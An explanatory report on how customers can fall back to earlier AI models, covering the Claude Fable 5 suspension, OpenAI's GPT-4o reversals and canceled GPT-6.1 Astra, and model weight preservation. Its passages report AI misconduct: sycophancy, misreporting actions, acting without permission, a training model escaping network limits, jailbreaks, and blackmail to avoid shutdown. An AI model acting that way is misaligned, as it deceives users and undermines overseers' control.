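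A company with many programs can send all requests through a gateway, a service between its software and the providers, instead of putting such a list in each program. Vercel, which sells one, advertises rules that replace the requested model name with another without any change to the customer's code. One person could then move a whole company back to an older model in minutes. But every program then depends on the gateway, and a careless rule can change the model for all of them at once.

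### Sending single requests to an older model

Providers have begun to build a narrower kind of fallback into their own services. When Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier that blocks certain cybersecurity requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company tells users when a request is blocked and sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, while their other requests still go to Fable 5. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding, so the older model will answer some of those too.

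Developers who use the API can get something similar through an optional setting called fallbacks, which Anthropic is still testing. It reruns a refused request on another model and charges that model's price. It works on the Claude API and on Anthropic's own platform at AWS, but not for large batches of requests. Anthropic describes it as a remedy for refusals, so customers should not count on it when the first model is missing.

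This approach removes much less than a withdrawal does, since users lose the newer model only for requests that trigger the classifier. It depends on the classifier recognizing the requests it is meant to catch, and on the older model staying in service. Because the older model regularly handles real requests, the company and its customers would probably notice quickly if it stopped working.

### What can change under a fixed name

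Pinning a model version fixes its weights, but its answers also depend on the surrounding software. Anthropic warns that changes to its routing, classifiers or sampling can slightly alter a model's behavior while its name stays the same. Microsoft, by contrast, states that security patches to its finished models do not affect their output.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three faults in its serving software made Claude's answers worse in August and September of that year. On 5 August, the company began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests until a routine change on 29 August greatly increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others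 had none.

The other two faults came from changes in late August. A configuration error occasionally introduced Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code. A rewrite of the sampling software exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs for the chips that run them. The bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word.

Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual complaints and did not investigate until late in the month. Its tests had missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company fixed the routing on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. It reversed the other changes between 2 and 12 September.

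Going back to an earlier model would not have been a reliable remedy. The stray characters appeared in both Opus 4.1 and its predecessor, Opus 4, and Anthropic believes the compiler bug may have affected Opus 3. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google had the same weights on different servers. They avoided both faults and were much less affected by the routing error, which peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock. For this kind of fault, the best fallback is the same model through another channel. Customers who want that option need to prepare for it because the channels use different model names. For example, claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 on the Claude API is claude-haiku-4-5@20251001 on Google Cloud and has a longer name on Bedrock.

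Providers also make deliberate changes under fixed names, most of them harmless or helpful. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. On 25 September it fixed a bug that had impaired image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, and advised customers who used images to repeat their tests. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, text from three existing Claude models has carried a watermark since 3 November, a hidden pattern that marks it as AI-generated.

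### Requests that one version accepts and another rejects

A fallback can also fail because the older and newer models accept different requests. *Backward compatibility*, a section of OpenAI's API reference, warns that the same instructions may work differently on two snapshots of one model. A request that worked on one generation of models may return an error on another.

Three settings on the Claude API have caused trouble of this kind. Temperature controls how random each word choice is, and top_p and top_k limit the words to choose from. Developers often set temperature to zero to get more consistent answers. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, new Claude models have rejected any unusual value for these settings with a 400 error. A developer complained in a forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, that the change deserved a deprecation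 period. But it affected only customers who moved to the new model, and Opus 4.6 continued to accept the settings.

That changed in part with the API version of 21 October 2026. An API version is a dated set of rules for writing requests, which customers choose separately from the model. The October version removes the three settings for every model, so a program that runs Opus 4.6 at temperature zero can fail when a developer updates the API version, even if the model stays the same. To keep such a program working, the customer has to pin both the model and the API version. In *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, Nagvekar (2026) makes the same point about Microsoft, which also dates its API versions separately, and recommends testing the model's behavior and the request format at every upgrade.

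These removals cause problems mainly for customers moving to a newer model. A request that leaves out temperature is valid on both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, so the setting would not prevent a rollback. Rolling back is harder when a program uses features that only the newer model has. GPT-5.6 introduced a "max" level of reasoning effort, and a program that requests it may get an error from GPT-5.5. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a way for the model to keep working while it waits for the results of a tool, such as a database search. A company that has built its product around that feature would have to redesign part of it before switching to an earlier model, and it is better to discover this in a test before a withdrawal.

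## The sudden suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and disabled it that Friday evening, after the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users. Customers who adopted the model on its first day had three days to work out how they would manage without it. It stayed offline until 1 July. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article on the dispute, no government had previously caused the suspension of general access to an AI model.

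### From release to removal

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detected requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or attempts to train competing models on its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity classifiers, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its program for organizations that defend important software.

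The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

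Anthropic said it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*, which would have given it until shortly before 7 p.m. The monitoring service Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's status notice, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), is timed at 00:50 on 13 June. If that is UTC, it was 8:50 on Friday evening in Washington.

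### Why an order about foreigners affected everyone

Anthropic disabled the models for all customers because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An online service usually knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. The order covered a Canadian engineer working in Texas but not an American on vacation in Spain.

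Requests from other companies' software would have been even harder to sort. When a shop's customer service program sends a question to Claude, Anthropic can see which company's API key the program used but usually not who typed the question. The shop may not know that person's nationality either.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to control access to AI by nationality. A developer with such controls might be able to keep a model running for Americans under a similar order, but it would need proof of citizenship from its users before the order arrived.

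### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic complied with the order but publicly disputed it the same day. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The company had received only verbal evidence of one technique, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

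Anthropic's argument depends on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak gets a specific kind of request past the safeguards, while a universal one opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable 5 for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. But it had acknowledged at launch that the AI Security Institute had made progress toward one during a brief test.

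Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent every narrow jailbreak. It argued that if finding one were enough reason to recall a model, developers could hardly release new frontier models at all. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from the company. Its account also became less reassuring. On 12 June it said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it said the report came from Amazon researchers, and that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic still regarded this as routine defensive work and said older models could do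 the same.

If that is right, a government that applied the same standard to every model would also have had to remove Opus 4.8, and perhaps several models before it. Customers could fall back on those models partly because the order was inconsistent in the way Anthropic complained about.

### The return

The company and the government negotiated for about two weeks. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June, allowing it to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". His letter mentioned no change for Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

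Cloud customers lost Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else but waited longer to get it back. The model returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible but gave no date, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports only that access there "followed soon after".

The suspension also cut short an introductory offer. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in paid subscriptions at no extra cost from 9 to 22 June, and subscribers lost the last ten of those 14 days. When the model returned, they could use it for up to half of their weekly limit until 7 July, and Anthropic later extended their access to 12 July. Some users complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before.

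### What happened to users and to other companies

In Anthropic's own apps, new sessions opened on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, while sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors. Many people probably noticed no difference, because Claude Sonnet was the default for most users, including those on the free plan, according to FreeAcademy's *Claude Fable 5 Suspended*, a guide for learners.

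API requests that named claude-fable-5 failed. Some developers already had code for retrying refused requests on Opus 4.8, following the instructions in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. But the API returns a refusal as a successful response, so code that checked only for refusals would not have detected the suspension.

Returning to Opus 4.8 could also change the answers without producing an error. Fable 5 always reasons before it answers, even if the developer leaves out the reasoning setting, but Opus models do not by default. A developer who had removed the setting for Fable 5 and then changed only the model name back might have got answers from Opus 4.8 without reasoning.

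Amazon, which resold Claude Fable 5, removed it at Anthropic's request. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces the notice in which AWS told customers that the change applied to all users in all regions and that they could keep using Opus 4.8.

According to Pulsetic's *In compliance with Anthropic and US policy, we have disabled Fable 5* (2026), Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents, removed Fable 5 from its personal assistant and moved customers' custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Customers set up these agents for their own tasks. Notion closed the incident on the evening of 1 July, after 18 days and 19 hours.

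Netlify, which hosts websites and runs a gateway to AI models, reported that requests for Fable 5 were failing. It posted the notice at 08:25 UTC on Saturday, more than seven hours after Anthropic's if both used UTC. Netlify marked the incident resolved on Monday 15 June, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), but the model did not return for another 16 days. Netlify may have had nothing left to fix, but a customer who took "resolved" to mean that Fable 5 was available and switched back to it would have seen the same errors again.

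The copies of the notices from Anthropic, AWS and Notion all list the incident as minor. The rating is understandable, since most models still worked, but a company that alerts its engineers only about major incidents might first have heard of the suspension from its customers.

### Usage and revenue

The clearest sign of a financial effect is in the Financial Times article *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Hammond (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the order, and then recovered. Annualized revenue (a month's revenue projected over a year) rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. The article gives no figure for June, so the size of the slowdown is unclear.

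More detailed evidence on usage comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an article on a personal website, counted how many trillions of tokens of text developers sent to each company's models there in June. GLM is a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Anthropic traffic figures for the first and third weeks are calculated from the rounded totals.

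| Week | All traffic | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | about 4.6 | 0% |
| 9–15 June | 29 | 20.7% | 5.95 | 0% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | about 5.7 | 4.7% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 5.63 | 6.7% |

The article concludes that the suspension gave Z.ai an opening and that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. But it measures Anthropic's loss from Fable 5's launch week, when interest in the model was highest. At the end of June, Anthropic's traffic was more than a fifth higher than in the week before the launch, although its share was 1.5 percentage points lower.

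Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the suspension. The open-weight model was a tenth of Fable 5's price and would probably have taken some customers from Anthropic even without the suspension. The article's figures also need some caution. It puts GLM's share at zero in early June, but its daily counts for an older GLM model come to nearly 2% of the first week's traffic.

Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5% after the launch week, and the suspension may not have caused all of that decline. OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, so they may have been quicker to leave. According to the research firm Forrester, cited in the same article, Anthropic's direct losses were limited because companies had not had time to build Fable 5 deeply into their systems.

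FutureSearch forecast how the suspension might affect Anthropic's valuation. After the government lifted the controls, its pessimistic estimate for 90 days ahead recovered from about $627 billion toward $720 billion, while its median estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These forecasts show how serious one analyst thought the episode was, but they are little evidence of actual losses. None of these sources measures how much work customers lost.

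The suspension might also have affected users of other Claude models, if displaced users overloaded them. On 23 June Anthropic reported elevated errors across several models in its apps and API. The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that the company began investigating at 14:19 UTC and had identified the problem by 14:25. The article treats the errors as another blow to users' confidence after the suspension, but does not suggest that displaced users caused them, and Anthropic had not published a cause.

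One user suspected a subtler effect. The Japanese blog post *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2* describes periods of poorer answers from Opus 4.8, starting in mid-June, that later passed. It does not claim that Anthropic changed the model's weights and suggests that the surrounding software could be responsible. Without comparable tests from before and after the suspension, the decline remains one user's impression.

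### Access to Mythos Preview

Members of Project Glasswing had used Claude Mythos Preview since April. Anthropic deprecated it on 9 June, the same day it offered them Mythos 5 as an upgrade. Three days later, the order cut off their access to Mythos 5.

Under Anthropic's terms at the time, deprecation closed a model to new customers but not to existing users. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so a member that had been using it should have been able to go back to it.

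Cisco and Dragos, an industrial security company, told Bloomberg that they still had access to Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*. About 200 organizations had been in the program, and Anthropic did not explain how it decided which ones kept access. It is unclear from the reports whether anyone who had already moved to Mythos 5 switched back.

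ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Glasswing before the order, but Anthropic then told it that it would not get access. The Next Web attributes this to the export rule, since American security firms kept the model and a European agency did not get it. However, deprecation alone would have closed Mythos Preview to ENISA as a new customer. With only three named cases, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

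Members that kept Mythos Preview had a closer substitute for Mythos 5 than Fable 5 users had in Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The main drawback was that Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as Mythos 5.

The defenders had this option only because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview running after it launched Mythos 5. If it had retired Mythos Preview at the launch, they would have had no Mythos model for at least two weeks, until the letter of 26 June allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. International members would have waited longer.

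### An easy case for rollback

In several respects, Fable 5 was unusually easy for customers to do without. Opus 4.8, only 12 days older, was still running and already answered the requests that Fable 5 declined. Most customers had used Fable 5 for three days at most, so little depended on it. Customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to store their data could not have adopted it, because using it required data to be kept for 30 days.

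Anthropic said that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. The payments company Stripe, which had early access, reported that Fable 5 had updated a codebase of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A company that had begun a similar project on 11 June might not have been able to finish it with Opus 4.8 after the suspension.

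Fable 5 remained a small part of Anthropic's business even after it returned. Hammond cites data from Ramp, a payments company that tracks spending by 70,000 companies, showing that Fable 5 leveled off at about 11% of their spending on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors mainly blamed its high price and said that older models could handle most business tasks. By late August, companies were spending more on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released a month earlier.

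Withdrawing Opus 4.8 would have been a much harder test. Willison (2026), in a blog post about Hammond's article, gives Ramp's figures for July, when Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of spending on Anthropic's models and Fable 5 for 8%. If the government had ordered Anthropic to disable Opus 4.8 that month, more than a quarter of this spending would have had to move to other models. The previous version, Opus 4.7, was still in service but little used, with only 1.7% of spending.

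## Reversals at OpenAI: GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 because a government ordered it to, but OpenAI has made similar decisions on its own. In April 2025 it reversed a faulty update to GPT-4o. In August it removed the model from ChatGPT, then restored it after protests. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that September.

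### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a safety problem as well as an annoyance, because many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

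The fault came from training, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

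Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's test questions, but none of them measured flattery. A small group of users who tried it also liked it, but this was weak evidence because people tend to like a model that flatters them. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI spent Friday and Saturday watching how people used the new version, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. This reduced the problem quickly because it didn't require switching to different weights. On Monday OpenAI began moving everyone back to the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back overnight,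 and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying users would get it later on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. They got the older version back automatically, but they had no say in the update either. OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and users who noticed the flattery on Friday had to wait for the company to act.

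### GPT-4o's removal and return in August 2025

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT with no notice period. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the old models disappeared from each account as soon as it received GPT-5, and that old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. A spokesperson explained in VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* that with a single model, users would not have to pick one for each task.

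In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, a ChatGPT user claims that OpenAI's customer support promised in writing in June that the company would not remove any existing models when GPT-5 came out. The claim is unconfirmed.

The launch showed why it is useful to keep the old model for at least a few days. GPT-5 in ChatGPT relied on software that chose a faster or more careful version of the model for each question. According to a post by Altman that Willison (2025) reproduced, this software was broken for much of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem far less intelligent than it was. People who already had GPT-5 couldn't return to GPT-4o in ChatGPT while OpenAI repaired the software.

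Other users disliked GPT-5 even when it worked. One person Willison quotes had used GPT-4o for creative work and roleplay, and found GPT-5 so different that it affected their ability to work. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers canceled their subscriptions. On 8 August, a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month.

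By 12 August all paying customers had GPT-4o in their menus by default. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again. Free users stayed on GPT-5, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits* (2025). GPT-4.5 returned only for Pro subscribers, who pay $200 a month, because it needs a lot of computing power.

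OpenAI was probably able to reverse its decision so quickly because it was still running GPT-4o for API users. It had to find enough computers to serve ChatGPT subscribers again, but it did not have to restore the model from storage.

### Retirement from ChatGPT in February 2026

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave 15 days' notice to the Plus and Pro subscribers whose complaints had brought the model back. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks, until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

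OpenAI argued that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and that retiring older models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It had restored GPT-4o because people needed more time to move their work and liked its warmth. It said it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

There was also a safety argument for replacing GPT-4o, although OpenAI did not make it in the January announcement. In an August 2025 post, which Willison quotes, the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A user who had become dependent on the model might be better off with a more careful one.

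However, Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarizes, pointed out that a sudden change could hurt people who already relied on ChatGPT for advice about their lives. This is mainly an argument for a longer transition. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with Altman's promise of plenty of notice, and it is much shorter than the three to six months that OpenAI promises developers for finished models.

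The 0.1% figure probably understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, but the percentage seems to cover all users. If one user in 20 was paying, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. A company can still reasonably decline to run a model for so few people. But daily use is a poor measure of a model's value as a fallback, because hardly anyone uses a fallback until something goes wrong with the main model.

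### Going back through the API

GPT-4o remained in the API after it left ChatGPT in February, and its API shutdown date in January 2027 gave developers 11 months more than subscribers. Developers whose programs used the model through the API didn't have to change anything in February, but a ChatGPT subscriber who wanted it back would have had to find or write another chat program that used the API. As early as August 2025, Willison expected a small but determined group of users to do this. They would usually pay for the text they sent and received instead of a fixed monthly fee, and their saved conversations and custom GPTs would stay behind in ChatGPT.

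Even then they might not get the same model, because the API's gpt-4o still points to the August 2024 snapshot. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. The version people missed in 2026 had probably changed since that snapshot in the respects they cared about.

ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI to roll back a model. When it does, as in April 2025, they don't have to do anything. API customers have to switch back themselves, and can do so without asking OpenAI as long as the older model is still in service.

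### Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an improved version of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026. It canceled the release in late September because of the results of internal tests. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model was less lazy than its predecessor but did not stay reliably within the limits users had set or report accurately on its own work. It misled users about which actions it had taken more often than GPT-6 Astra did. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that it also sometimes started tasks without permission and tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

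After the flattering update, OpenAI had promised to treat deception and other behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good. The cancellation is consistent with that promise. The decision was also easier in one respect, because tests had clearly shown the fault, whereas in April 2025 the only warning had been the impression of a few testers.

Stopping a model before release is the least disruptive form of rollback because customers are already using the fallback. Customers' software already requested GPT-6 Astra, and they knew which jobs it could do. Nobody had rewritten instructions for GPT-6.1 Astra or promised a client something that only the new model could deliver. If OpenAI had released it in October and withdrawn it in December, some customers would have had to undo two months of work.

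OpenAI bore most of the cost. It lost whatever the model would have earned that autumn and part of what it had spent on development. Some of that work may still be useful, since InfoCity reports that OpenAI intends to train the model further and build other GPT-6 models from it. Customers missed the improvements in writing and long tasks but kept what they already had.

They also had a new model to try almost immediately, as OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*). It came close to GPT-6 Astra on several tests at about a fifth of the price. At first subscribers could use it in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but not in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

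Canceling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra left in service models with similar but milder faults. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives OpenAI's results from a test of whether models try to get around warnings. GPT-6 Astra tried in 17.4% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 23.5% and GPT-6 Sol in 64.4%. The article doesn't include a figure for GPT-6.1 Astra, so these results cannot show how much safer customers were without it.

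The developer also keeps a canceled model, and its employees can go on using and training it. Canceling the model therefore protects customers from its faults, but not the company or anyone the model's agents might reach from inside the company's network.

### The September pause

OpenAI also paused work on its most capable models that month, for a different reason. On 20 September, a model in training that was not supposed to have live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But an automatic stop failed, and the training run continued for about two and a half hours. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI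 scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

OpenAI ended that training run and decided not to train the model further. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the pause also covered any "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Inference means running a finished or partly trained model to get answers, and tool use means letting it search the web, run programs or operate other software.

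Taken alone, that wording could alarm a customer. If it had applied to models in service, ordinary questions would still have worked, but programs that let GPT-6 Astra edit files or search databases would have stopped working. Their owners would have had to switch to an older model that OpenAI did not count among its most capable.

The pause doesn't seem to have disrupted customer services. Exame describes the work that resumed as training and internal inference, and reports that OpenAI's changes affected research environments separate from the ones customers use. OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Sol during the pause. Any effect on customers was probably indirect, through delays to future models.

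Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Exame reports an 11-day pause, apparently counting from the incident. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the wider decision to Friday 25 September, which would make the pause six days long. It was OpenAI's second pause in three months, and the company expects to need more.

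### Speed, cost and the state of the earlier version

The table compares the four decisions about releasing or removing a model. It omits the pause because that didn't move customers from one model to another.

| Decision | Speed | Who bore most of the cost | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Reversed about five days after the rollout began | ChatGPT users, who got bad answers in the meantime | In use until days before |
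| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | Promise to reverse after one day, in all paid menus after five | Free users, who did not get it back | In service in the API |
| GPT-4o retirement, February 2026 | 15 days' notice, no reversal | Subscribers who still preferred GPT-4o | In service in the API only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Stopped before release | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra in service everywhere |

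In April 2025, OpenAI took about three days to recognize the fault and another two to undo the update. Even if it could have switched models in an hour, OpenAI would have left the flattering version in place for most of that time. The August reversal was fast because users could see at once that GPT-4o was gone, and they complained within hours.

Users' leverage also affected who lost access to the model. Subscribers could cancel, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for them. Free users had less leverage and would have been expensive to serve. In February, if OpenAI's figure is right, too few people still used GPT-4o to change the decision.

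In April and August 2025, OpenAI returned people to a model they had used less than a week earlier. Bringing GPT-4o back to ChatGPT would have been harder if OpenAI had also stopped running it in the API.

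## Stored weights and what it takes to run them again

OpenAI could return GPT-4o to ChatGPT within days in August 2025 because it had never stopped running the model for developers. Once a company has retired a model everywhere, customers can go back to it only if the company still has the weights and can run them again. Suppose again that on 3 December 2026 someone discovered a serious fault introduced in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had retired the previous version, Opus 4.1, four months earlier, but it has promised to keep the weights. How much that promise helps customers depends on its terms and on how long a restart would take.

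### What Anthropic promised

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small and low-cost first step.

The part about public models makes no exception for small or unpopular ones. The promise also seems to include models that Anthropic had already retired, because the words "moving forward" come only after the part about internal models. Anthropic had retired 12 versions by then, from Claude 1.0 to the two versions of Claude Sonnet 3.5, which it retired a week before the announcement. It did not list these versions or confirm that it still had all their weights.

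Anthropic did not define "significant internal use". This matters little for most internal models, because no customer's software ever requested them. It could matter for a model with a restricted release, such as Claude Mythos Preview, because it is unclear whether access for about 200 organizations makes it "publicly released". The commitment also leaves out versions that customers have fine-tuned.

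Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company does. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomed the promise but objected that it ties the models' fate to Anthropic's. He thought Anthropic could also commit to having others take over the weights if it closed, and to keeping them private until they were safe to release. Software companies sometimes make a similar arrangement, called escrow, in which a third party holds a program's source code and gives it to customers if the company fails.

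A takeover could be as awkward as a bankruptcy. Anthropic recently listed its shares on the stock market, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, so it could change owners. A buyer that absorbed Anthropic could argue that the company's lifetime had ended. In a bankruptcy, the weights would be among the company's most valuable assets, so creditors would probably want to sell them to the highest bidder.

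A more serious gap for someone who needs a fallback is that Anthropic has not promised anyone outside the company access to a stored model. On its lifecycle page, it says only that it hopes to make past models public again "at some point". It has not committed to a time for restarting one, or said whether it keeps the software that ran each model along with the weights. It also has no outside custodian, so customers have to trust that the files exist and still work.

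Besides the weights, Anthropic promises to keep a report on each model after its deployment, including an interview in which the model can comment on its development and state preferences about future models. Anthropic first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the popular name for the later version of Sonnet 3.5. The model was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models, and Anthropic then published a support page for them. If Anthropic had to restart a model quickly, its engineers would find a list of known faults and recorded test answers more useful than the interview.

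### Shutdown avoidance as a reason to keep the weights

Anthropic made the promise for the sake of users, researchers and the models themselves, not to provide a fallback. This may explain why the promise doesn't include a restart time. The reasons that concern the models are the hardest to assess.

Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that took harmful actions in tests to avoid replacement. It objected most to a successor that did not share its values, and strongly preferred to argue its case by ethical means when they were available. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom points to related Anthropic research in which models facing shutdown in simulations attempted blackmail and even murder. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's summary could have been more careful about how willing Claude was to act this way, even in extreme circumstances, but agreed that it can happen.

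Preserving weights might reduce this behavior in later models, which will know from news in their training data how AI companies treated earlier ones. A model with some aversion to replacement has less reason to resist it if the company has kept every old model and sometimes brought one back than if replacement has always been permanent, because the loss is smaller. Mowshowitz makes a version of this argument, and adds that it doesn't require believing that current models are conscious.

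For this to work, a model must learn of the promise, believe it, and regard a file in storage as a form of survival. The last condition looks doubtful. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026), an unfinished essay written for the research group Anima Labs, opens with a passage by Claude Opus 4 about its own ending. The model is troubled there that its conversations will become fewer and then stop. Storing its weights would not change that, since a stored model has no conversations.

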